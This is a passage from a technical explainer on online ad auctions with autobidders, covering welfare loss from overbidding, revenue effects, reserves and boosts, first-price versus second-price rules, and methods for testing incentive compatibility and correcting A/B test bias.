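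These results leave out the harm ads do to users. Some platforms estimate a dollar value for how much an ad annoys people and rank ads by bid minus that amount. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the price of anarchy of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction has no upper limit when ads are ranked this way.

Suppose an autobidder wins a slot worth $1 for nothing, which leaves it $1 of slack in its return-on-spend target. A second slot is worth one cent to it, and its ad there would cost users $1. It can bid just over $1 and win the second slot for $1. Total value minus the cost to users is then one cent, compared with $1 if the second slot had stayed empty.

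### Typical markets probably lose much less

The price of anarchy measures the welfare loss in the worst equilibrium of the worst market, not the average loss or the chance of a large one. Still, a guarantee of half the optimal welfare is little reassurance in a large market, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that global advertising spending passed $1 trillion in 2024.

A simulation by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of a more ordinary case. It covered 100 random markets, each with 100 advertisers and a million page views, and up to 15 advertisers competed for four positions on each page. Advertisers overbid heavily in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, with an average multiplier of 3.66, yet total welfare was only 2.6% lower than in the generalised second-price auction.

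They didn't compare either figure directly with the best possible welfare, but the first-price auction provides that benchmark. A first-price autobidder with a single multiplier bids exactly its value, so each position goes to the right ad. Welfare in that auction was 4.6% higher than in the generalised second-price auction. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction therefore fell about 7% short of the optimum, much less than the worst-case shortfall of 50%.

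The 7% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from entirely synthetic data and depends on how much advertisers differ from each other. Deng and colleagues deliberately made the advertisers dissimilar, because similar ones would end up with roughly equal multipliers and lose almost nothing. Balseiro and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. A market in which a few advertisers face almost no competition on their best searches could lose considerably more than 7%.

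### How much of the value reaches the seller

When budgets don't bind, overbidding can lower welfare relative to truthful bidding, but it can't lower revenue. Every bid is at least the bidder's value, so the second-highest bid on each item, which sets its price, is at least the second-highest value.

This comparison assumes that each advertiser's target equals its value. If some advertisers set targets below their values to maximise profit, part of the apparent overbidding is truthful bidding, and the comparison overstates the seller's gain from the switch to autobidders.

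When every autobidder spends exactly up to its target, revenue equals welfare, so both are at least half of the best possible welfare. Under truthful bidding, revenue can be less than half of the best possible welfare, as in the two-item market, where it is one cent.

Return-on-spend targets don't always bind. Balseiro and colleagues simulated auctions using a major search engine's data and found that some value maximisers couldn't hit their targets exactly, because a slightly higher bid can win a large block of items at once. As a result, revenue and welfare differed.

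At the other extreme, revenue can be close to zero. If two autobidders each want a different slot and nobody else wants either, both pay nothing however high their multipliers are, and their return-on-spend constraints stay slack. Since $R = 0$ in this market, the inequality $W \ge W^* - R$ implies that it is efficient.

Revenue can vary greatly between equilibria in which the same bidders win. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a market in which one autobidder always wins an item worth just over $1 to it, and its rivals value the item at a tiny amount. If that amount is one cent, the price is one cent when all the rivals have multipliers of 1 and $1 when any of them has a multiplier of 100. If the winner wants nothing else, welfare is the same in both cases. Across equilibria of any one market, welfare can differ by a factor of at most 2, but revenue has no such limit.

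### Why a seller may prefer an unequal equilibrium

Adding two slots to the symmetric market with values of $2 and $1 made a one-sided equilibrium more profitable for the seller than the balanced one. This advantage grows with the number of slots on which the dominant autobidder sets the price without winning.

Suppose there are ten such slots, which the shoe shop values at $2 each and both autobidders value at $0.50 each. Revenue in the balanced equilibrium is $14. If one autobidder dominates with a multiplier just below 4, each slot sells for almost $2, and revenue is almost $23. The seller gains about $9, even though the outcome loses $1 of value.

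In the markets that Li and Tang construct for their hardness proof, prices also depend on which autobidder in a symmetric pair dominates. A third bidder buys a good worth $0.50 to it, and only one bidder in the pair also wants that good. The price is $0.50 if that bidder dominates and $0.10 if its partner does.

For similar reasons, more competition can reduce revenue. Suppose the shop wants five slots worth $2 each and bids truthfully. An autobidder values each slot at $0.20 and gets another item, worth $2 to it, for free. It raises its multiplier to 10, ties the shop's $2 bids, and uses up its slack on about one of the five slots. The seller earns $10.

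A new bidder arrives that values the autobidder's free item at $2.40 and bids truthfully. The autobidder can't afford to match that bid, so it loses the item and all its slack, and its multiplier drops to 1.2 or less. The shop now gets all five slots for $0.20 to $0.24 each. Revenue falls to between $3 and $3.60, although total value rises from $10 to $12.40.

Jiang and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders*, find that when value maximisers are present, offering an item to everyone at one fixed price can earn more than a first-price auction with that price as its reserve.

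A limit on total spending also means that an advertiser that has already reached its target can't pay more for some items without giving up others, so extra revenue from one place can come out of another. Li and Tang took bidding data from two ad networks on the same platform, with 59,330 bidders and 222,791 goods, and simulated reserve prices on only one network at a time. With reserve prices on the first network, its revenue kept rising after the platform's total had stopped growing, so its further gains came entirely from the other network.

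### Who pays the higher prices

Bidders' surplus is the value they win minus what they pay, and welfare is that surplus plus the seller's revenue. Bidders therefore lose whatever the seller gains, plus any lost welfare. In the two-item market, their surplus falls from $1.99 to $0.01. Half of that loss goes to the seller, and the other half is lost welfare. Each bidder loses $0.99 of surplus, but bidder 1 cares only about the value it wins, which rises by a cent.

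Few results measure how the cost of overbidding is divided between autobidders and truthful bidders. The best available is Guan and colleagues' simulation of four autobidders and a truthful outside bidder. The autobidders lost 21 cents of surplus per auction by bidding independently, and the outside bidder could have lost at most 3.3 cents, so the autobidders bore at least 86% of the cost. Their share would still have been at least 80% if they had met their targets exactly instead of overspending.

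The autobidders paid most of the monetary cost of their own overbidding. But they aim to maximise value, and they won more of it than they would have by bidding truthfully, while the outside bidder, which aims to maximise surplus, lost some. These results come from one market with four autobidders for every truthful bidder. A truthful bidder would have more to lose in a market where it wins more of the items. The simulations by Deng and colleagues and by Balseiro and colleagues can't show how much more, since they include only value maximisers.

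Among value maximisers, who loses depends heavily on which equilibrium is reached. Li and Tang computed several equilibria for small random markets with 10 bidders and 14 goods, and compared the value each bidder won in its best and worst equilibrium. The worst value was over 20% below the best for more than half of the bidders, and over 80% below for more than a quarter. The gaps were only slightly smaller for the bidders that won the most value. Gaps were smaller in markets with 50 bidders and 100 to 300 goods, but large ones were still common.

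## Choosing the auction rules

Overbidding wastes value when an autobidder spends its slack on items that another bidder values more. A platform can shrink the slack, make those items more expensive to win, or change what winners pay so that slack never arises.

The table compares the options, with $\gamma$ as the accuracy of the platform's estimates of bidders' values.

| Rule | Is bidding one's value best against fixed rival bids? | Is reporting the true target always safe? | Price of anarchy |
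|---|---|---|---|
| Second price | Yes | No | 2 |
| Second price with reserves or boosts | Yes | No guarantee | $2-\gamma$ |
| Second price with both | Yes | No guarantee | $2/(1+\gamma)$ |
| First price, one multiplier | No | Yes, unless advertisers split campaigns | 1 with only autobidders and no budgets |
| First price, free bids | No | No | 2, or about 2.19 with utility maximisers |
| Randomised truthful rule | Yes | No | About 1.9 for two bidders |
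| Randomised first price | No | No guarantee | 1.8 for two bidders |
| Generalised second price | No | No | 2 with one multiplier, unlimited with free bids |
| Direct reports of targets and budgets | No value bids | Yes | No general bound |
| Posted price | Yes | No guarantee | No welfare bound |

### Reserves and boosts

A platform that predicts clicks and sales already has an estimate of what a slot is worth to each advertiser. Balseiro and colleagues show how to use such estimates even when they are rough. With accuracy $\gamma = 0.8$, the estimate for a slot worth $2 is between $1.60 and $2.

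The simplest way to use the estimate is to set it as the bidder's personal reserve price. In the two-item market that lost half its welfare, bidder 1 won a $1 item for free and spent the slack on an item worth one cent to it. An 80-cent reserve on the first item leaves it only 20 cents of slack, enough for about a fifth of the second item. Welfare rises from $1.01 to about $1.80, out of a possible $2.

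The reserve has the same effect as a close competitor, so the price of anarchy is $2-\gamma$, as in the earlier calculation for markets with strong runners-up. Revenue is at least $\gamma$ times the best possible welfare.

The platform adds an amount called a boost to each bid and ranks bidders by the resulting score. The winner pays the runner-up's score minus the winner's own boost. Suppose each boost is half the bidder's value. The shoe shop bids its value of $2 and has a score of $3, while an autobidder that values the slot at $0.60 bids $2.50 and has a score of $2.80. The shop wins and pays $1.80, but it would have lost without boosts.

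Bidding one's value remains best in this auction, because the price is the lowest bid that would have won. The autobidder keeps its slack, but boosts raise the price it pays for items that other bidders value more. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, prove that boosts of $c$ times each bidder's value give a price of anarchy of $(c+2)/(c+1)$, or 1.5 when $c$ is 1. As $c$ grows, welfare approaches the optimum but revenue approaches zero, because the seller deducts the winner's boost from the price.

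Reserves and boosts work better together because reserves reduce the slack and boosts make it harder to misuse. Balseiro and colleagues prove a price of anarchy of $2/(1+\gamma)$ for the combination, which guarantees at least 90% of the optimal welfare at $\gamma = 0.8$. These guarantees hold for any mix of value and utility maximisers.

A utility maximiser should still bid its value, but reserves can take most of its profit. The shop now pays at least $1.60 for a slot it values at $2, however weak the competition. The platform can predict the chance of a sale, but only the shop knows what a sale is worth. If the platform infers this from the shop's past bids, the shop has a reason to bid low, as Kanoria and Nazerzadeh warned. If the platform's estimate is too high, the reserve can exceed the shop's value and leave the slot unsold.

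Balseiro and colleagues used data from a major search engine to simulate how far reserves and boosts close the gap between welfare in the plain Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction and the best possible welfare. At $\gamma = 0.5$, reserves closed 48% of the gap, boosts 34%, and both together 63%. Reserves had no effect on welfare until the autobidders lowered their multipliers in response. Boosts helped immediately, but part of the gain disappeared as multipliers rose.

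The estimates in this test were better than "$\gamma = 0.5$" suggests. They averaged 75% of the true value with almost no variation, whereas real prediction errors differ from slot to slot. The platform therefore had nearly the right ranking of bidders.

Deng and colleagues' boost experiment, which included budgets, has a similar weakness. Boosts proportional to value raised welfare in the VCG auction by at most 2.3%. Boosts based on a benchmark allocation raised welfare by up to 8.2% and revenue by about 7%, but the researchers had set the budgets so that this benchmark was optimal. A real platform would have to find a good benchmark first. Revenue also fell when the boosts began and recovered only as the autobidders used their extra slack, so a short trial would have made boosts look worse than they were.

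### First price with one multiplier

In a first-price auction, an autobidder that must use one multiplier bids exactly its value, as explained earlier. Deng and colleagues prove that if all bidders are such autobidders, with return targets and no budgets, every equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare. The seller collects all of it as revenue. In the two-item market, each bidder wins its own item for $1, and bidder 1 has no slack to use for overbidding.

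This rule is also AIC, as Alimohammadi and colleagues prove for both return targets and budgets. It holds for return targets because an advertiser that reports a target 10% too loose pays 10% too much for everything it wins, while one that reports a target that is too tight only loses items. Rivals don't react in either case, because their bids depend only on their own values and targets.

For the same reason, a utility maximiser can't lower a rival's multiplier by raising the rival's payment. A rival that wins pays its own bid, whatever the losing bids are.

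The weakness, as Alimohammadi and colleagues warn, is that advertisers can split their campaigns. An example from Deng and colleagues shows why this matters. Bidder 1 values two items at $4 and $1, and bidder 2 values them at $1 and $2. With one campaign each, bidder 1 wins the first item for $4 and bidder 2 wins the second for $2.

Now suppose bidder 1 puts each item in its own campaign. It enters half its true target for the first and three times its true target for the second. The campaigns bid $2 and $3, and both win. Bidder 1 gets $5 of value for $5, so it still meets its true target overall. Total value drops from $6 to $5, and bidder 2 can't win either item back without overpaying.

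A platform could forbid different targets for different campaigns, but advertisers also have honest reasons to use them, such as products with different profit margins.

Budgets weaken the welfare result too. Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023), in *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, prove that the price of anarchy with one multiplier rises to $n$, the number of bidders. An advertiser may have to choose between a multiplier that wins nothing and one that wins more than the advertiser's budget covers.

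### What a truthful bidder gives up

A utility maximiser that bids its value in a first-price auction never makes a profit, because it pays its value whenever it wins. To profit, it has to bid below its value, and the right amount of this shading depends on what its rivals are likely to bid.

In Liu and Shen's example, the bidder's value and the highest rival bid are each spread evenly between $0 and $10. In a first-price auction, the bidder does best by bidding half its value, which earns an average of $0.83 per auction. Bidding truthfully in a second-price auction against the same rival bids earns an average of $1.67.

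But autobidders that bid their values under first price would overbid under second price. If they doubled their bids, the truthful bidder would also earn $0.83. In this example, the bidder prefers first price only if second-price rivals would overbid by more than a factor of two. This comparison makes first price look better than it is, because it assumes that the bidder knows the distribution of rival bids, which a truthful second-price bidder doesn't need to know.

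Shading can also give an item to a bidder that values it less. If the shop values a slot at $2 but shades its bid to $1.40, it loses to an autobidder that values the slot at $1.50 and bids that amount.

### First price with free bids

Few platforms can force every autobidder to use one multiplier for all its bids, particularly if outside firms run some of the autobidders. When autobidders can choose each bid separately, rivals' bids determine prices again, so slack returns, along with the incentive to report a false target.

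The price of anarchy is then 2, as Liaw and colleagues proved for fixed bids and *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* proved for random ones. An autobidder could always bid its value on every item and exactly meet its target, so in equilibrium it must win at least as much value as it would by doing that. If bidding its value would lose an item that it values more than any other bidder does, another bidder is paying more than that value for it. Welfare plus revenue is therefore at least the best possible welfare, as in the second-price proof.

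Under first price, a utility maximiser earns nothing by bidding its value, so it cannot fall back on that bid, and the ratio rises to about 2.19 in mixed markets. With utility maximisers alone, the ratio is about 1.16 under first price and 1 under second price. Accurate reserves also help in mixed markets, where the ratio falls smoothly from about 2.19 to 1 as the estimates behind the reserves improve.

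With budgets, the ratio can again reach $n$. Suppose ten bidders each have a budget of $1 and value the only slot at $10. Giving each a tenth of the slot produces $10 of liquid welfare, but a single winner produces only $1. Liaw, Mehta and Zhu show that the ratio returns to 2 if no slot is worth more to a bidder than that bidder's budget, which is true of almost any real ad campaign.

### Letting chance pick the winner

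Liaw and colleagues prove that a different pricing rule can't beat 2 in deterministic auctions where the highest bidder wins and prices rise with bids. Randomised rules can do better, at least for two bidders.

In their randomised first-price auction, a bidder wins for certain only if it bids at least $\alpha$ times as much as its rival. If its bid is $\beta$ times the rival's, with $\beta$ between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$, it wins with probability

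$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln \alpha}\right).$$

The winner pays its bid. With $\alpha = 4$, equal bids each win half the time, and a bid twice as high as its rival wins 75% of the time. To shut out a bidder that bids its value of $1, an autobidder must bid and pay $4, which uses up its slack much faster than before. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the price of anarchy is at most 1.8.

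A truthful randomised rule by Mehta achieves about 1.89. It also guarantees the slot to the higher bidder only when the gap between the bids is large, but it sets payments so that a utility maximiser does best to bid its value. It isn't AIC, because it belongs to the class of symmetric truthful auctions that Alimohammadi and colleagues ruled out.

Both rules give up some welfare in ordinary cases to protect against extreme ones. If two bidders with values of $2 and $1 bid truthfully in the randomised first-price auction with $\alpha = 4$, the $1 bidder wins a quarter of the time.

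The worst-case benefit of randomisation also shrinks as the number of bidders grows. Liaw and colleagues prove that no rule that treats bidders alike can guarantee a ratio below about 1.71 with ten bidders or 1.96 with a hundred. According to the 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, finding a rule that beats 2 for any fixed number of bidders is an open problem. Real ad auctions often have more than two serious bidders, so randomisation looks more useful in theory than in practice. The best argument for it is that the 1.8 bound still holds when bidders have budgets.

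### Several positions and the generalised second price

The welfare guarantee of the generalised second-price auction (GSP) depends heavily on how autobidders bid. As noted earlier, the price of anarchy is 2 when they use one multiplier. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) finds that it has no upper limit when they can bid freely. The exact bound depends on how quickly clicks fall from one position to the next.

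The problem is that an autobidder may benefit from bidding below value to get a cheaper position. In an example from Deng and colleagues, with the values scaled up to dollars, page 1 has two positions, and the lower one gets 90% as many clicks as the top one. Page 2 has one position.

| | Page 1, top position | Page 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | $10 | $8 |
| Bidder 2's value and bid | $9 | $0 |
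| Bidder 3's value and bid | $0 | $10 |

With one multiplier, bidder 1 takes the top position on page 1 for $9. This leaves it $1 of slack, which won't cover the $2 it would lose by buying page 2. If it instead bids almost nothing on page 1, it gets the lower position there, worth $9 to it, for free. It then has enough slack to buy page 2 for $10, and ends up with $17 of value for $10. Total value falls from $28.10 to $26.

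The guarantee of one half requires the rightful winner to bid at least its value, which bidder 1 doesn't do on page 1. Reserves can restore a guarantee by forcing bids up. Balseiro and colleagues prove a ratio of $1/\gamma$ for GSP and first-price auctions with free bids, which is 1.25 when $\gamma$ is 0.8.

GSP is truthful for a different kind of value maximiser, whose target applies to each auction separately. In the earlier example, the top position gets 100 clicks and the second gets 80. A utility maximiser that values a click at $2 prefers the cheap second position. A bidder that only wants the most clicks at no more than $2 each prefers the top position at $1.90, and gets it by bidding $2.

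Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017), in *GSP — The Cinderella of Mechanism Design*, argue that GSP succeeded, although theorists favoured VCG, because advertisers are value maximizers. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) reaches the same conclusion by working out which auctions are truthful for such bidders. An autobidder with an average target isn't a value maximizer in this sense, because it will pay $2.50 for some clicks if others are cheap.

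The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes a solution for pages that attract both utility maximisers and bidders with a separate target in each auction. If the platform knows which bidders are which, it can rank everyone by bid and charge VCG prices to the utility maximisers and GSP prices to the others. Each bidder then does best by bidding its value.

### Asking for targets and budgets directly

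If a platform knows every advertiser's values, it can set allocations and payments from their reported targets and budgets, without bids. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows when reporting both truthfully is a dominant strategy.

An auction must meet two conditions for advertisers to report their budgets truthfully. Reporting a larger budget must never win an advertiser less, and if overstating the budget wins more, the advertiser must be charged more than its true budget. For example, if a shop has $1,000 and would win extra sales by claiming to have $1,200, the auction has to charge it more than $1,000. The conditions for a return target are similar. A second-price auction with autobidders violates the first condition, as in the example of the shop that won 30 more sales by reporting a lower target.

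One payment rule that always works charges each advertiser the most that its reported limits allow. Xing and colleagues' auction ranks ads by scores that the platform can adjust for each advertiser. It converts each budget into an equivalent return target so that it only has to compare targets. In their tests, it generally achieved over 90% of the revenue and welfare of the best methods that ignore truthfulness.

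This design requires the platform to know every value exactly. That is plausible for an advertiser that asks for as many sales as possible, but the design can't accommodate a manual bidder whose value for each sale is private. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues reports that a seller facing only value maximisers without budgets can do as well as if it knew everything, if it knows either their values or their targets. This isn't possible in general with utility maximisers.

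When a value maximiser's value and target are both private, the best deterministic way to sell to it alone is to set a price for buying and pay a fixed subsidy for not buying. The seller doesn't need to ask for the target.

### Posted prices

A posted price is even simpler. The seller names one price, and the first bidder willing to pay it gets the item. A utility maximiser should simply buy whenever the item is worth more than the price.

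Jiang and Skoulakis analyse this rule for markets that mix the two kinds of bidder. A value maximiser chooses a cut-off so that the items it buys above it are worth the price on average. If its values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and the price is $6, it buys every item worth $2 or more, because these average $6. It therefore buys 80% of the time, whereas a utility maximiser with the same values would buy 40%.

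At any price, this value maximiser buys exactly as often as a utility maximiser whose values are spread evenly between $5 and $10. Jiang and Skoulakis prove that every value maximiser has an equivalent utility maximiser, which lets them apply older results about utility maximisers to mixed markets. They find that the best single price earns at least $1/e$, or 37%, of the highest revenue that any mechanism could achieve. In some markets it earns no more than about 38%, so the guarantee can hardly be improved.

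This guarantee covers revenue, and the paper gives none for welfare. The first willing buyer may not be the one who values the item most. The guarantee also assumes that the seller knows how values are distributed. A second version learns the price from experience, but buyers who expect this may hold back to keep later prices low.

### How the formats compare in simulations

Worst-case bounds can't rank auctions that share the same bound, but Deng and colleagues compared auctions directly in the simulations described earlier. They gave each search and each advertiser random characteristics. An advertiser's value for a search depended on how well the two matched, so different advertisers had high values for different searches. Targets followed a power law, with a few very large ones. The autobidders adjusted their multipliers for 25 rounds in each of the 100 markets.

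The table shows results relative to GSP with the same kind of bidding. Welfare is total value minus the estimated cost of ads to users, and profit is revenue minus that cost.

| | First price | GSP | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average multiplier | 1.00 | 2.63 | 3.66 |
| Welfare, one multiplier | +4.60% | 0 | −2.59% |
| Profit, one multiplier | +4.67% | 0 | −2.65% |
| Welfare, separate multipliers | +3.90% | 0 | −2.26% |
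| Profit, separate multipliers | +2.81% | 0 | −3.14% |

The auction rules rank by how much they charge for the same bids. A winner pays most under first price and least under VCG, so first price leaves the least slack for overbidding. Separate multipliers reduced first-price welfare by 1%, far less than the worst-case loss of one half.

These results may favour first price more than a real market would. Every bidder was a value maximiser, so nobody shaded bids. The advertisers also kept the same targets in every auction format, although a change of format gives them a reason to adjust their targets.

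### Why a platform might keep second price

The second-price auction is easy for a manual bidder, who can bid its value without studying its rivals. It can also be more profitable for a platform that competes with other platforms.

*Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) models advertisers that spread their spending across platforms and give each platform's autobidder a separate target. An advertiser does best when the last sale it buys on each platform costs the same. In a second-price auction, that sale's cost equals the advertiser's bid. In a first-price auction, the cost exceeds the bid, because a higher bid also raises the price of every sale the advertiser was already winning.

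Suppose rivals' bids are fixed and an advertiser wins 10 sales for each dollar it bids per sale, so a $50 bid wins 500 sales. Raising the bid by a dollar wins 10 more, at an added cost of about $50 each under second price and about $100 each under first price. An advertiser that can buy more sales elsewhere for $50 each would cut its first-price bid to $25.

Whether this reaction is strong enough to matter depends on the market. When both formats give every slot to the right bidder, the better format depends on the product of two numbers, one measuring how sharply advertisers' bids respond to a change of format and the other how close their values are. Second price is better for every platform, regardless of market share, if the product exceeds 1, and first price is better if it is below 1.

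First price does at least as well as second price if advertisers must use the same bid on every platform, or if only one large advertiser reacts. It can also do better when second price would misallocate many slots. The model shows that second price can be the better choice, but it has only two kinds of auction and no budgets, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

In this model of competing platforms, an advertiser gives different platforms different targets, and none of them need equal its real limit. The AIC result for first-price auctions covers a single platform, so it doesn't guarantee truthful targets here.

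Platforms have reasons unrelated to overbidding for choosing their auction rules. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues give two for using first-price auctions in display advertising. First-price auctions are more credible because a winner can check that it paid its own bid, whereas the price in a second-price auction is the runner-up's bid, which only the seller sees. Citing Google, they add that advertisers spend with more confidence when they pay what they bid.

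A platform that tests a switch to first price can easily misread the result. Autobidders adjust quickly, but at first they still use the targets that advertisers chose for the second-price auction, so revenue initially rises or stays level. Advertisers then notice that they are getting less from the platform, lower their targets there and spend more elsewhere, and revenue may end up below where it started.

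## Testing whether truthful bidding is safe in a real market

Trials can mislead bidders as well as platforms. A bidder that tries a new bid in a few auctions learns what the bid earns while rivals' bids stay fixed, but truthful bidding is risky when rivals react. Before testing, a bidder should find out whether its rivals have return-on-spend constraints, since that affects how much testing it needs.

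### Do rivals have return targets?

A platform that runs its advertisers' autobidders can look up their targets, but an outside bidder can't, and neither can an exchange that sells to independent buying firms. Bids alone don't show whether a bidder is truthful, because a $3 bid could come from a truthful bidder with a value of $3 or from an autobidder with a value of $2 and a multiplier of 1.5. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes that bidding agents often maximise return on investment instead of profit, but that researchers can't easily tell from field data which theory fits the bids because they rarely observe bidders' values. Researchers who estimate values from bids must first assume what bidders are maximising, as Rashid and colleagues did when they treated app-store advertisers as utility maximisers.

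A change in the reserve price gives better evidence. When the reserve rises, a utility maximiser without constraints keeps bidding its value, but a value maximiser with a return target pays more for its cheap wins, has less slack and lowers its multiplier. In the simple market where every item is worth $1 and prices are spread evenly from zero, the best multiplier falls from 2 to 1.8 with a reserve of $0.60, and to 1.6 with a reserve of $0.80.

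Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme (2018), in *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers*, analysed data from a field experiment that randomised reserve prices on AdX, Google's ad exchange. They found that a significant set of buyers lowered their bids when reserves went up. Classical auction theory doesn't predict this, but a minimum return on investment would explain it.

This is good evidence that buyers face constraints, but not that they overbid. A utility maximiser with a return target never bids above its value, yet it may also cut its bids when prices rise. The experiment took place before Google moved the exchange to first-price auctions, so buyers there no longer face the same rules.

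In another field experiment, bids moved the other way. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports that reserve prices raised a major publisher's revenue by 35% compared with no reserve, and finds evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions. An earlier version, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, reports that with no reserve, about 19% of advertisers were short of their minimum and raised their bids by about 20%. Higher reserves increased these figures to 32% and 25%.

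| Rival | Reaction to a higher reserve | Does it bid above its value? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser, no constraint | None | No |
| Utility maximiser, binding return target | Usually bids less | No |
| Value maximiser, binding return target | Usually bids less | Yes |
| Bidder with a binding budget | Often bids less | Only some value maximisers |
| Bidder short of its minimum impressions | Bids more | Yes |

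A truthful bidder has less reason to manipulate the last kind of rival, because making that rival pay more doesn't lower its bids, and taking slots from it may raise them.

### Measuring the gain from a different bid

The next step is to check that the auction itself rewards truthful bidding. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, measure this with incentive-compatibility (IC) regret, the most that a bidder could gain on average by bidding something other than its value:

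$$\text{IC regret}(v) = \max_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[u(v,b) - u(v,v)\big].$$

Here $u(v,b)$ is the gain of a bidder with value $v$ that bids $b$. This is different from the regret of a learning autobidder.

Suppose a slot is worth $10 to the shoe shop and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. In the middle row, the seller sets the reserve at half the highest bid.

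| Auction | Best bid | Gain from best bid | Gain from bidding $10 | IC regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second price | $10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Second price, reserve at half the highest bid | $8 | $4.00 | $3.75 | $0.25 |
| First price | $5 | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |

The shop can run the test without knowing the auction's rules. Each day it splits its auctions at random into blocks, bidding its true value in one block and a different amount in each of the others. It records how often it wins and what it pays. It then tries bids more often if they have done best or have had few tries, so it wastes less money on bad bids. More blocks let it test more bids but leave fewer auctions for each. In simulations by Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, a moderate number of blocks worked best.

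Truthful bidding can hurt a bidder who had nothing to gain from bidding untruthfully in one day's auctions, if the seller uses its bids to set later reserve prices. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018), by Lahaie and colleagues, tests for this by changing bids systematically and measuring later costs. It finds that several natural test designs fail.

One flawed design adds the same amount to every bid. Suppose the shop is the only bidder on a site and bids $3 for 40% of the slots and $1 for the rest. A reserve of $3 earns the seller $1.20 per slot and a reserve of $1 earns $1, so the seller chooses $3. If the shop adds $1 to every bid, a reserve of $4 earns $1.60 and a reserve of $2 earns $2, so the higher bids lead the seller to lower the reserve from $3 to $2. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this problem because the best reserve rises by that factor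 too.

Random splits can fail too. If the seller computes one reserve per site and the shop raises a random half of its bids on each site, both halves face the same reserve and the test shows no difference. The shop has to vary its bids between the groups of auctions that the seller uses to set reserves, and it may have to guess what those groups are.

*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) runs two experiments on the same traffic. One checks whether truthful bidding is best within each auction, and the other checks whether past bids affect the gain from bidding truthfully later. On data from a major ad exchange, the tests could detect first-price auctions and second-price auctions with changing reserves, even when the seller used the bids only after a delay.

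Platforms have easier methods because they can rerun auctions on a computer. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) computes its measure from such simulations. Colini-Baldeschi, Leonardi and colleagues (2019), in *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss*, need only one run because they measure envy, which is how much more a bidder would gain by taking another bidder's position at the price that other bidder pays. In the earlier generalised second-price example, the shop's envy of the second position is $110, which is also what it would gain by lowering its bid to $1.80. They prove that envy is at least as large as IC regret for a large class of rules for pricing page positions, and that the two are equal when all bids differ.

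### Why these tests miss rivals' reactions

All of these methods compare bids in the same competitive environment. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka assume that each auction's outcome rule, which includes the competition, is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In a typical industrial test, *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) took 1,000 logged auctions and multiplied one ad's bid by ten factors from 0.2 to 2, leaving everything else the same. *EGA-V2* (2025), a later advertising system design, still measures how much an advertiser could gain by misreporting its bid in a given auction.

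Such a test would miss the $0.80 that U gained in the three-item market by bidding $9.50 on item A, which it didn't want to win. Suppose U enters thousands of identical rounds, bidding $9.50 on A in a random half and its true value of $4 in the rest. R pays an average of $6.75 for A and still has enough slack to win everything, so U gains nothing in either half.

If U raises its bid in 95% of the rounds, R lowers its multiplier to 1.2, and U gains $0.80 in every round, including the 5% in which it bids truthfully. In both tests, U gains the same amount whether it raises its bid or bids truthfully, because R uses one multiplier for all the rounds. U would conclude that the higher bid is worthless, although using it in every round would earn $0.80 a round.

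The 2019 experiment on past bids could in principle detect a rival's reaction, since it looks for delayed effects. But the bidder would have to split the traffic so that different rivals' campaigns fell into different groups, and the bidder can't see which traffic a rival's campaign covers.

More efficient testing also leaves out other bidders' reactions. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, study how many trial auctions a tester needs when the rules are hidden. The number of trials needed to find a single violation could double with each extra bidder. Detecting that a mechanism is far from incentive compatible takes a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of bidders divided by the size of the violation to be detected. Their test picks a bidder at random and varies its bid while holding the others'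 bids fixed.

### Experiments that let rivals react

Platforms face the same problem when they run A/B tests, which apply a new rule to one random group and the old rule to another. Li and Tang measured the resulting bias by simulating each rule across the whole market and comparing the results with those of an A/B test.

The first experiments randomised auctions, using real bidding data. A boost of 5% of each bidder's value had almost no effect on revenue when applied to every auction, but some A/B tests showed a loss of more than 1%. When the platform's existing boost was halved, the error in measured welfare also exceeded 1%. Li and Tang say errors of 0.5% are large enough to change a platform's decisions. The bias arises because each advertiser has one multiplier for both groups of auctions, so a change in one group alters its bids in the other.

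Randomising advertisers was much worse. Li and Tang simulated markets with 200 bidders and 400,000 slots, gave half the bidders new settings for adjusting their multipliers, and repeated each comparison in 100 markets. The table shows the change in revenue from the new settings.

| Comparison | True effect | Simple A/B test | A/B test with Li and Tang's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2% | +13.2% | +0.9% |
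| 2 | −0.7% | +3.1% | −0.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% | +13.5% | −0.2% |

Bidders with more aggressive settings win auctions from the other group, but they can't do that once everyone uses those settings. In the third comparison, the simple test also showed that 5.3% more of the revenue came from advertisers that finished close to their targets. The true effect was a fall of 3.6%, so the change looked better in the test but was worse on both measures.

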